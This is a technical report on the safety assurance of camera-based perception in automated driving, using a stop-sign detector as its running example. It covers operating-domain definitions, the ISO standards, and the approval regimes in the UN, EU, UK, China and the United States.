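# Safety assurance of camera-based perception in autonomous driving: operating conditions, adversarial robustness and the safety case

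## Camera perception and what safety assurance has to show

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the road, objects and signs around the vehicle. Vehicles that steer and brake themselves carry several kinds of sensor, including cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Cameras matter most for things whose meaning depends on colour, shape or print, such as lane markings, traffic lights and signs. The software that finds these things in an image is usually trained on labelled examples. Safety assurance means showing someone with the authority to refuse approval that such a system is safe enough for the road.

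ISO 21448, a standard for vehicle functions that depend on sensing their surroundings, sets the goal as the absence of unreasonable risk (ISO, 2022). Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a risk is unreasonable when society's moral standards make it unacceptable in its context. A camera system that sometimes misses a sign can therefore meet this goal, but its maker has to show how often that happens, in which conditions, and how the rest of the vehicle responds.

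A stop-sign detector makes a good running example because *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) covers the whole chain of work for one, from the safety requirements through data and tests to a written argument. Richard Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, wrote it for BSI, the British standards body. It applies ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, to a camera-based traffic-sign detector. It shows a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times. Hawkins assumes that other work deals with hardware faults, and does not cover deliberate attacks.

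### Who watches the road

How much safety depends on the cameras varies with who has to catch their errors. SAE International, an engineers' association that writes many vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). ISO 21448 uses the same levels and divides the work between the driver and the system as follows.

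| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback when the system cannot continue | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver | The driver | The driver | Does not apply |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Shared by the driver and the system | The driver | The driver | Restricted |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system | The driver | The driver | Restricted |
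| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system | The system | A user who is ready to take over | Restricted |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system | The system | The system | Restricted |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system | The system | The system | Unrestricted |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Level 2 and below are driver assistance in the broad sense (SAE uses that name only for Level 1). The system may steer and brake, but a human remains responsible for watching the road. At Level 3 and above, an automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. The levels describe assigned roles. SAE International points out that a driver who stops watching while adaptive cruise control is running still has the driver's role. A level applies to the feature in use, so the same car, with the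 same camera, can operate at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on another.

ISO 21448 illustrates what the boundary means for perception with a car that has a Level 2 motorway assistant and an interior camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if three things coincide: some condition leads the assistant to steer a wrong path, the driver is inattentive, and some other condition stops the camera from detecting the inattention. A Level 4 system does not rely on a driver, so a perception error can affect how the car drives unless another part of the system catches it. UN News (2026) reported that new United Nations rules require an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

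The last column of the table concerns the operational design domain (ODD), which is the stated set of road, weather, light and traffic conditions in which a system is designed to drive. ISO also includes the state of the system in the ODD, such as the vehicle's speed and the capability of its sensors. An ODD might include motorways by day in light rain but exclude fog. Such limits make a safety claim testable, since nobody can show that a detector works in all weather everywhere. They also require the vehicle to recognise when it is about to leave its ODD.

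### From camera frame to driving decision

Suppose a car approaches a junction with a stop sign. Its camera delivers a stream of frames, each a grid of pixel values. In the architecture Hawkins describes, each frame passes through pre-processing, detection and classification. The results feed a tracking database, which the driving decision depends on.

Pre-processing evens out light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes the image. It can also reject a frame that is too dark, too noisy or shows damage such as dead pixels, which can trigger a safe state for the whole vehicle. This filter lets the detector's designers make assumptions about the images it receives. A filter that is too loose passes images unlike any in the detector's training, while one that is too strict makes the car lose its view of the road or stop unnecessarily. Resizing is also a risk because a distant sign may cover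 only a handful of pixels in the original image.

The detector then places a bounding box around each object it finds, using four coordinates to fix the box's corners. Later stages receive no information about an object without a box, so if the detector misses the stop sign, the car may drive into the junction. A misplaced box can also be dangerous, because a sign's position helps determine which traffic it governs. If the system misplaces a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving a motorway, a car on the main carriageway can brake abruptly.

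Classification gives each box a label from the list of sign types in the ODD. This step is only conceptually separate from locating the boxes, because Hawkins uses a YOLO-type ("you only look once") detector, in which one neural network produces boxes and labels together. If a stop sign gets the wrong label, the car may not stop. A tree or advertising board labelled "stop sign" can also make the car stop in moving traffic, where the vehicle behind may hit it or swerve out to overtake. Lowering the detector's threshold for reporting a sign does not solve both problems, because it produces more false signs along with more real ones.

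The detections and data from other channels then update an object database, which tracks objects of interest and estimates their position and motion. Its capacity is finite, so the software has to merge some entries and discard others. It might merge the stop sign with a neighbouring sign, or drop it while a lorry blocks the view. In either case, the database loses the stop sign even though it was detected correctly in earlier frames.

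The decision component uses this database to choose whether to brake, wait for more evidence or carry on. The same sign appears in many frames as the car approaches, and the system architect specifies how many frames of detection are enough. Requiring more frames filters out isolated false detections that could otherwise stop the car, but each extra frame of waiting reduces the distance left for braking. Because the detector has many chances to find the sign, missing it in a single frame is rarely a hazard, but missing it in a run of frames at a critical distance is. The example's requirements on the detector follow from this difference.

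### Why ordinary software verification falls short

Engineers have long verified safety-critical software by writing down what a program must do, reviewing the code against those requirements and testing each one. This works well for a function that converts wheel rotation into road speed, because a reviewer can compare the code with the formula line by line.

The first difficulty in recognising a stop sign is specifying what counts as one. British regulations fix the sign's shape, colour and lettering, but no document lists every pattern of pixels a camera may record when it sees one. The sign may be faded, tilted, half hidden by a hedge or lit from below by headlamps. Somebody also has to decide the right answer in borderline cases, such as a photograph of a stop sign on the side of a van. ISO calls such gaps insufficiencies of specification, and its example is a system that cannot handle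 uncommon road signs because its specification omits them.

Reading a detector's code helps little, because its behaviour comes from data. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the detector's outputs match the labelled examples. The program that applies those weights is fairly ordinary and contains no rule for recognising a red octagon, so a reviewer can find it flawless while the detector still misses signs. In Hawkins's use case, the development process produces many different candidate models, and developers choose between them by measured performance. An engineer who discovers that the detector misses signs at dusk has no faulty line to correct. Retraining with more dusk images changes weights that also affect detection at noon, so the daytime tests have to be run again.

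That leaves testing, which is difficult because errors cluster. A learned detector tends to fail repeatedly in conditions that its training data covered thinly or in which the image holds little information. Suppose a detector misses a stop sign in one frame out of ten, and the car fails to stop only if the detector misses the sign in all five of the frames that count. If the misses are independent, the probability of failure is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. Now suppose instead that one approach in ten is foggy, and that the detector misses every frame in fog and none elsewhere. The miss rate averaged over all test images is the same as before, but the car now runs one stop sign in ten. Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes, and testers have to find out where. Hawkins notes that YOLO-type detectors are difficult to generalise to open-world settings, which makes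 this harder on the open road.

### Four sources of danger and four standards

A car can miss a stop sign for reasons that need quite different remedies, and the industry has divided them among four standards.

A defect in the camera's electronics can freeze the image, so that the detector keeps receiving a picture of an empty road from several seconds ago. Functional safety and the ISO 26262 series cover faults of this kind. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) limits the series to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Typical remedies are self-tests and duplicate circuits. A new edition is in preparation, and a draft of one part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), went to ballot on 14 October 2026. The draft's scope still excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it.

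Low sun can hide a stop sign from a camera that is working correctly. The sensor cannot record both the glare and the dark face of the sign in one exposure, so the sign is lost from the image. ISO 21448 calls the safety concern in such cases safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) and analyses them as a chain of cause and effect. The low sun is a triggering condition. It activates a functional insufficiency, which is a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. Here, the insufficiency is the camera's limited range of brightness. The system does not detect the sign, and the car behaves hazardously by failing to stop. Harm follows only if the scene also contains, for example, a crossing cyclist, and nobody regains control in time. Engineers can break the chain at several points, for instance with a better sensor, a map that records the sign,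 or an operational design domain (ODD) that excludes low sun. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be classed as a kind of systematic fault. It treats them separately because ISO 26262 covers deviations from an intended function that is assumed to be safe.

In another failure, the camera delivers a clear image of a stop sign with a branch across it, but the detector mislabels the sign because few training images showed signs behind foliage. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 includes insufficiencies of AI algorithms in its scope. ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024 with guidance for learned components, including how to derive their requirements, manage their data and analyse their errors. The two documents overlap by design. ISO explains that ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448 to cover insufficiencies of AI systems and adapts ISO 26262 to cover their malfunctions. ISO/PAS 8800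 is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full international standard. In October 2026, ISO registered a project for the first part of a full series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026).

The remaining failure is an attack, in which someone puts stickers on the sign in a pattern calculated to make the detector label it as a speed limit. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and refers attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, but the sticker attack fits that standard awkwardly. *Road Vehicles* (2021), SAE International's catalogue entry for the standard, describes requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in electrical and electronic systems, their components and their interfaces, from concept to decommissioning. The person with the stickers breaks into none of these, and the camera records the altered sign correctly.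 A manufacturer can still bring the case under the standard by treating the camera as an interface and the sign as an attack through it. However, the published scope does not mention such inputs, and the standard prescribes no particular technology. Krzeszewski (2025), in *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition*, expected development of a revision to start in 2026 and to take three years or more.

These divisions are less clear in a vehicle's records than in their definitions. Graffiti on a sign counts as an attack if the vandal meant to fool cameras and as ordinary wear otherwise, but the image can look much the same either way. Manufacturers that assign each standard to a separate team therefore need someone to take responsibility for cases that don't clearly belong to one team.

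### Robustness and the safety case

Graffiti and stickers also mark the boundary between environmental and adversarial robustness. Environmental robustness is how well performance holds up under natural variation such as rain, fog, glare, darkness and dirt. Adversarial robustness is how well it holds up against inputs someone has chosen to cause an error. The distinction does not depend on how much of the image changes, since heavy fog alters nearly every pixel and a sticker only a few.

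Fog and adversarial attacks differ in how they arise. Fog occurs with some frequency, so a test team can sample foggy approaches, estimate a miss rate and weight it by how common fog is. This suits the acceptance criteria in ISO 21448, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. An attacker searches for a pattern that works and then chooses the junction where it will be used. Good results in fog, or on average over random stickers, are therefore little evidence that the system will withstand an attack.

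ISO/PAS 8800 relies on each project to build its own safety argument, because ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too quick to change, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. A safety case is a structured argument of this kind, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Draft United Nations rules give the safety case a similar role. The law firm Sidley, in its summary *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), calls it the "organizing mechanism" for the manufacturer's demonstration of safety.

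For the stop-sign detector, the main claim would be that it finds stop signs reliably enough for this vehicle within this ODD. Hawkins divides the supporting argument into five fragments, which cover the safety requirements, their translation into measurable targets, the data, the choice of model and the final verification. Each fragment links a claim to documents that a reviewer can inspect, and the reviewer's hardest questions are about whether the documents support the claim. A high score on test images supports the main claim only if the images resemble the roads and weather in the ODD and the score reflects what the car needs to stop.

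## Finding out which rules apply and what evidence they ask for

To find out which rules apply to a car with a stop-sign detector, a manufacturer must first establish who watches the road while the feature is on, what the feature does, and where and when the car will go on sale. If the detector is part of a Level 2 assistant, driver-assistance rules apply and the driver still has to see the sign. If it is part of an automated driving system (ADS), a European authority must grant approval before the first sale, and the detector is part of the evidence for that approval. United States federal law requires no such approval.

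Under all of these regimes, the authority approves a vehicle with regard to its ADS, not a detector by itself. A camera supplier therefore passes its test results to the vehicle manufacturer, who has to make the argument for the whole car. In October 2026 the UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency raised the idea of approving an ADS as a separate unit, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN working papers on vehicles, lists the difficulties they saw: the requirements are hard to split, companies might withhold information from one another, and legal responsibility is unclear.

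### The two UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted the same requirements for self-driving cars in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which one country's approval of a vehicle holds in the others. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition of approvals. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the GTR.

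Both rules apply from Level 3 upwards and require much the same evidence. The manufacturer first describes the operational design domain (ODD). According to Sidley, the description must cover geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other traffic the vehicle will meet. If a car reads stop signs in daylight and light rain, its description must include both conditions and may also need to include their combinations. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) notes that ODD attributes can depend on one another, as can their values. For example, a car may drive at 80 km/h on a dry road but only at 50 km/h in heavy rain.

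The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, meaning its own safety procedures from development to use on the road, with periodic internal and external audits. This provides evidence about the organisation, such as who approves a detector retrained on dusk images for customers' cars and who makes sure the daytime tests are rerun, which an auditor might ask about.

In the safety case, the manufacturer has to show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk, using evidence about the vehicle from simulation, track tests and road tests. The manufacturer also has to show that each test environment is credible, which for cameras is hardest with simulation. Real fog whitens the picture, blurs edges and scatters headlight beams. If simulated fog only whitens the picture, a good score in the simulator is weak evidence of how the system will perform on the road. The authority can ask for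 demonstrations or further tests.

After release, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports safety-relevant events to the authorities. The vehicle has to store data for this purpose. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a May 2026 amendment proposal that would have the vehicle's recorder keep camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 50 km/h a car covers about 97 metres in seven seconds, so an investigator looking into a missed stop sign could see most of the approach.

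The January 2026 draft's perception requirement, as quoted by Sidley, is that a system "detect and respond to objects and events" that are "relevant" to the driving it does. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no technology. It therefore specifies no minimum detection range, permitted miss rate or fog density in which a sign must remain detectable. The manufacturer also has to work out what "relevant" covers. A stop sign facing the car's own lane plainly counts, and one facing a side road may count too, because it indicates that other traffic should give way.

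The rules similarly leave open how a car should respond when it leaves its ODD. An ADS that cannot continue must reach a mitigated risk condition, a stable, lower-risk state that is usually a stop. A UK paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists ODD exits, collisions, faults and failed handovers to a user among the reasons for doing so. According to a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements establish when the car needs to reach this state but not how. Under the proposal, the car is expected to end up stationary with its parking brake on. If fog thickens beyond the ODD as the car approaches a junction, the manufacturer must already have chosen how the car recognises the fog, what limit applies and which manoeuvre it makes, and must defend all three choices in the safety case.

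### A careful driver as the benchmark

The rules hold an ADS to the standard of a "competent and careful human driver" instead of setting thresholds. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* takes this phrase from the draft's central principle.

That driver is not a real person who can be tested, so the manufacturer has to explain how it applies the idea. A drafting proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes two types of approach. One starts from a reference driver, perhaps with data on how real drivers perform, and the other starts from how the car should behave. For a stop sign, the first might compare the car's rate of missed signs with that of good drivers, while the second might require the car to slow down whenever glare hides a place where a sign could stand. The proposal does not presume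 that either is better, lets manufacturers combine them, and calls for care in selecting and interpreting data on drivers.

The choice of drivers can change the human benchmark considerably. Suppose the drivers in a data set overlook one stop sign in 10,000, but only one in 50,000 after an analyst removes those who were drunk, exhausted or using a phone. The second group better matches "competent and careful" and makes the benchmark five times stricter. An assessor told only that the car beats human drivers would not know which group the manufacturer had used.

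### When the UN rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 will enter into force on or about 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. The United Nations (2026) sent the treaty notification to the parties on 30 July 2026, which started a six-month period for objections. If too few object, the Regulation counts as adopted at the end of that period and enters into force the same day. A country that objects or opts out does not have to apply it. The secretary of the UN working party behind the rules also gave January 2027 as the date when speaking to the news agency AFP, but UN News had expected entry into force about a month after the June vote.

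GTR No. 26, by contrast, was established by the June vote but places no duty on a manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that each party is expected to start that process and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it cannot incorporate the rule.

A guidance document will help manufacturers and authorities interpret both texts without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the working party approved it in September 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. If these dates hold, the Regulation will be in force for some weeks before its guidance is final. The text was still changing in November.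 According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide on NewlyPossible.org, a late addition allows an ADS to combine sensor data with context such as maps. A manufacturer could then argue that a map entry backs up the camera at a known junction, though the map would not help with a temporary stop sign at roadworks.

A second drafting phase is also coming. In November, seven parties including the European Union, China and the United States asked for authority to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with drafts due by January 2028 and January 2029. A manufacturer planning a car for 2029 can therefore expect the requirements to have changed.

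### Europe and Britain

The EU's own rule for driverless vehicles is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers the ADS of "fully automated vehicles", so Level 3 falls under other rules. An authority or its technical service assesses the manufacturer's safety management, safety concept and validation results, paying particular attention to simulation results. The manufacturer also reports data from vehicles in use.

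The law lists a minimum set of situations to test. According to slides from DG GROW, the Commission department responsible for industry, these include lane changes, turning and crossing, emergency manoeuvres, and pedestrians or cyclists crossing the road. The manufacturer then generates further scenarios from the car's ODD. If the ODD includes stop-controlled junctions in low sun, they would be a natural addition.

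Until this year, the EU allowed such vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. It also added technical requirements that come closer to a perception test than the UN rules do. The tester puts the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path at up to eight kinds of place, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp, and the car must stop before it.

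But the manufacturer specifies that object. The regulation defines it as the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature can detect and react to, so its size depends on the capability under test. A company whose cameras struggle to detect toddlers could in principle declare a larger object and pass. The approval authority, which sets the pass and fail criteria and can require additional tests, has to recognise that the feature may encounter toddlers in car parks.

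UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping is older and much more exact. It is a Level 3 rule, although Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, lists it among the rules for driver assistance. The regulation's definition of the ODD refers to operation "without any intervention by the driver" (quoted in DGITM, 2022, a paper on ODDs from the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility).

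This regulation does set a perception threshold. For a car that keeps its lane at up to 60 km/h, the manufacturer must declare a forward detection range of at least 46 metres, which the car covers in about 2.8 seconds at that speed. The system also needs a strategy for conditions that shorten the range, such as slowing down or handing control back. One model that accompanies the regulation also quantifies how a careful driver brakes, starting 0.75 seconds after recognising a danger and reaching at most 0.774 g. The regulation can be this precise because it covers one task on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate opposing traffic. Stop signs are very rare on such roads, so the regulation is of little use for the running example.

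Britain also requires a separate authorisation decision. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State authorises a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which the feature may drive, which gives the ODD legal force. The Act also calls for a statement of safety principles that aims for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", but it sets no numerical requirement for cameras. A company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle as its "authorised self-driving entity". Withholding safety-relevant information or giving false information can be a crime, so a manufacturer that leaves its worst fog results out of the file risks prosecution as well as refusal. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it aimed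 to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

### China

China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024 and excludes automated parking, for which the industry ministry is consulting on a separate rule. *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布* (唐 and 周, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua, mentions two Level 3 models that had already received conditional permission in 2025.

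The Chinese standard shares the UN benchmark of a competent and attentive driver, and the ministry enforces the standard through vehicle type approval. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes three layers of assessment. Assessors review the company's safety capability, then audit its safety documents, and a third party runs confirmatory tests. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) explains that these tests combine simulation, track and road driving under named companion standards. The manufacturer must also tell users about the ODD and the system's limits.

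Some of the added detail directly affects cameras. The UN text doesn't specify how a car should reach a safe stop, but the Chinese standard requires a Level 3 car to be able to change lanes and to aim for the roadside if its user fails to take over. The car may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes pulling over unsafe. A car that hands over control because fog has blinded one camera must therefore still sense well enough to judge a gap in the next lane.

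*Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, whose compiler used language models and advises readers to check the official texts, lists a draft mandatory standard for testing compliance with traffic rules. A proposed revision of the road traffic law would require cars to pass such a test before entering production. This would come closer to testing the handling of stop signs directly than anything in the UN rules.

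### The United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal official has to approve a car before sale. None of these standards sets a performance level for an automated driving system's perception. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and some, such as California, require permits.

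Federal regulators act mostly after a vehicle is sold. NHTSA can investigate a suspected safety defect and order a recall, although manufacturers often recall vehicles before they are ordered to. Under federal vehicle safety law, a defect can be in performance as well as in a part or material. A detector that misses stop signs in low sun could therefore lead to a recall even if no component has failed and the car meets every standard. NHTSA's investigation of how Tesla's driver-assistance software performs in poor visibility relies on this power to investigate defects.

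In Europe, a manufacturer must convince an authority that a car is safe before selling it. In the United States, the manufacturer can sell the car without submitting a safety case, and NHTSA learns about weak perception from crash reports, complaints and its own inquiries. Rare conditions such as freezing fog are a problem for both systems, because the European assessor may never see a test in them and NHTSA may not see a pattern until several cars have driven through stop signs.

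The United States voted for GTR No. 26, but Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the text into its own regulations. Federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, while the GTR mostly requires a justified argument. NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance instead. It opened a docket on 31 July 2026 and will take comments until 31 July 2027, with a possible extension. Its proposed topics include safety cases, safety management, ADS capabilities and methods for testing them. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA plans to release draft chapters one at a time. A manufacturer may therefore learn what the agency regards as good evidence on one topic well before another.

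### When the driver is still responsible

Most drivers will first encounter camera perception in a driver-assistance system, which the new UN rules do not cover. UN Regulation No. 171 applies to systems that control both steering and speed while the driver supervises. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, states that these systems "support – but do not replace – a driver". Much of the evidence therefore concerns whether the system detects that the driver has looked away, and whether warnings and instructions accurately describe what it can do. A missed stop sign is still a safety problem, but the safety case can rely partly on the driver to catch it.

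China has a separate standard for combined driver assistance systems, GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* describes different requirements for single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-assisted driving, with track tests, road tests and document review. According to the article, 70 percent of new Chinese passenger cars have combined driver assistance. In the United States, the same defect and recall powers apply at every level of automation.

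A car that offers both kinds of feature needs evidence for both, even if the supplier delivers one detector with one set of test results. A miss rate that is tolerable with an attentive driver can be far too high when the user is reading a book.

### Should the law set a number?

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the UN rules told the World Forum the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, welcomed the choice in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). He thinks developers avoid the confusion of a different approach in every country when the rules favour no particular technology or use.

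A perception threshold would also be hard to write well. If a rule required a car to detect 99 percent of stop signs from 50 metres, a detector that found every sign in clear air and none in fog would pass as long as fog made up no more than one percent of the test images. The law could set a separate figure for fog, but then it would need others for glare, snow, dirt and darkness, and for their combinations. Some new systems also have no detector to measure. In "end-to-end" driving, which Japan has asked the UN group to look at, one AI model handles everything from the camera image to the driving decision, and it need not produce a list of signs for a tester to score.

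Critics can answer that without numbers the outcome depends on the assessor. Given the same fog results, one authority might ask for another winter of tests while another grants the approval. Under the 1958 agreement, the approved car could then also go on sale in the first authority's country. When Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to those that receive an approval from abroad, the UK replied that it covered only those granting one. Manufacturers have an incentive to apply to the least demanding authority.

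The text partly supports these critics. A UK paper of September 2026 found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no specific provisions for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, said in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the rules were the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology. China evidently wanted more detail too, and wrote it into its national standard.

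Regulation No. 157 suggests that legal thresholds make sense when the driving task is narrow, the roads are alike and the required distance follows from speed and braking. General driving meets none of these conditions, but a manufacturer should still set its own thresholds where the law has none. It can calculate how far away its car must detect a stop sign at each permitted speed, state how often the car may fail to do so, and show where both figures come from. An assessor can check that calculation, and should be reluctant to approve a car whose safety case lacks one.

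### The regimes compared

Deliberate attacks on cameras raise separate questions under the UN's cybersecurity rules, which the table leaves out.

| Regime | Who approves | ODD evidence | Perception evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (Level 3 and above, from about 30 January 2027) | A national approval authority, with recognition by other parties | Full description of places, roads, weather, light and traffic | Safety case and credible tests; no numerical threshold |
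| GTR No. 26 (Level 3 and above) | Depends on national law | As for Regulation No. 185 | As for Regulation No. 185, once a country adopts it |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as amended (fully automated vehicles) | An EU member state's approval authority | ODD description and scenarios derived from it | Results for a minimum set of scenarios; for valet parking, stopping before the smallest relevant object |
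| UN Regulation No. 157 (Level 3 lane keeping) | A national approval authority, with recognition by other parties | Conditions within limits that the regulation fixes | Declared detection range, at least 46 metres at 60 km/h |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (self-driving features) | The Secretary of State | Locations and circumstances for each authorised feature | Evidence that the car drives safely and legally; no figure in the Act |
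| China, GB 44721-2026 (Levels 3 and 4, new types from 1 July 2027) | The industry ministry, through product approval | ODD and limits, which the manufacturer must also explain to users | Document audit and third-party tests in simulation, on track and on road |
| United States, federal law (all levels) | Nobody before sale; the manufacturer certifies | No federal filing before sale | No ADS perception standard; NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls |
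| UN Regulation No. 171 (Level 2 assistance) | A national approval authority, with recognition by other parties | System limits and what the driver needs to know about them | Tests of the assistance together with the driver's supervision |
| China, GB 47955-2026 (Level 2 assistance, from 1 January 2027) | The industry ministry, through product approval | Conditions for each of three system types | Track tests, road tests and document review |

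## Defining the conditions in which the system may drive

Most of these regimes require the manufacturer to describe the operational design domain (ODD), and the wording of that description determines what the manufacturer has to prove about the stop-sign detector. "Suitable for light fog" is too vague, because it doesn't specify how much fog a tester should produce or when the car should stop driving. An ODD is testable if two engineers with the same measurements of the road, the weather and the light would agree on whether the car may drive.

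### What an ODD describes

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), the international standard for describing an ODD, sorts conditions under three headings. Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, such as road types, lanes, signs, junctions and roadworks. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light, and the radio and positioning signals the car relies on. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself. Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a British specification better known as PAS 1883, introduced most of this scheme but left the format open. ISO 34503 added rules for the format, and *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard.

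A missed stop sign can involve all three headings, because the sign is scenery, the fog in front of it is an environmental condition, and the lorry that hides it is a dynamic element. Khastgir classifies signs by type (regulatory, warning or information), by whether their message can change, and by whether they are permanent or temporary. None of these attributes describes a sign's physical condition, although Hawkins's use case includes damage and obscuration among the six things that can make the detector fail. The manufacturer has to add both, which the taxonomy allows.

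A manufacturer that defines its ODD in broad terms may commit to more than it intends. Under Khastgir's rules, an ODD that includes a general category includes everything in that category. Allowing "regulatory signs" therefore includes a temporary stop sign on a tripod at roadworks, and allowing "rain" without a limit includes a cloudburst.

An ODD also leaves out behaviour. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) point out that it describes where a system may drive but not what the system must demonstrably do there. For example, listing stop-controlled junctions does not establish where the car must stop or how long it must wait. The ODD does not define how other traffic behaves either, and this gap led to an April 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, to correct the UN guidance on safety cases. ISO covers behaviour in scenarios, which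 combine ODD conditions with events and actions, such as a cyclist crossing as the car approaches in rain. Testers then need scenarios inside the ODD, at its boundary and outside it.

### The design, the route and the present moment

ISO distinguishes the ODD from two other sets of conditions. The target operational domain is what a car is likely to meet where it will be deployed. The current operational domain is what surrounds the car now.

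Suppose a manufacturer designs a shuttle to read stop signs when visibility is at least 200 metres. An operator wants to run it along a river valley where fog reduces visibility to 100 metres on some autumn mornings. One morning, visibility at a junction is 150 metres. The 200-metre limit is part of the operational design domain (ODD), the autumn fog is part of the target domain, and the 150-metre visibility is part of the current domain. The shuttle should not be driving at that junction, but the operator cannot predict this problem from the ODD alone or tell from the valley's weather records when it has occurred.

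Comparing the ODD with the route before launch shows how often the shuttle will have to stop or stay in the depot. If the route includes conditions outside the ODD, as it usually will, ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk, including a fallback manoeuvre for when the shuttle leaves its ODD.

### Replacing words with measurements

Khastgir gives units for most weather and light conditions, and suggests classes for some of them.

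| Condition | Measurement | Classes in PAS 1883:2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Millimetres per hour, with the time and area of the average | Light below 2.5; moderate 2.5 to 7.6; heavy 7.6 to 50; violent 50 to 100; cloudburst above 100 |
| Fog | Meteorological optical range in metres | None |
| Snowfall | Visibility as a person judges it | Light above 1 km; moderate 0.5 to 1 km; heavy below 0.5 km |
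| Ambient light | Lux | Day above 2,000; low ambient light 1 to 2,000; night below 1 |
| Sun | Height above the horizon in degrees, and position relative to the car | In front, behind, left or right |

Khastgir requires a rainfall limit to state the averaging time and area as well as the unit, because rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres. If 10 millimetres fall in ten minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly average is 10 mm/h, which is heavy rain. During those ten minutes, however, the camera has to operate in rain falling at 60 mm/h, which is violent rain.

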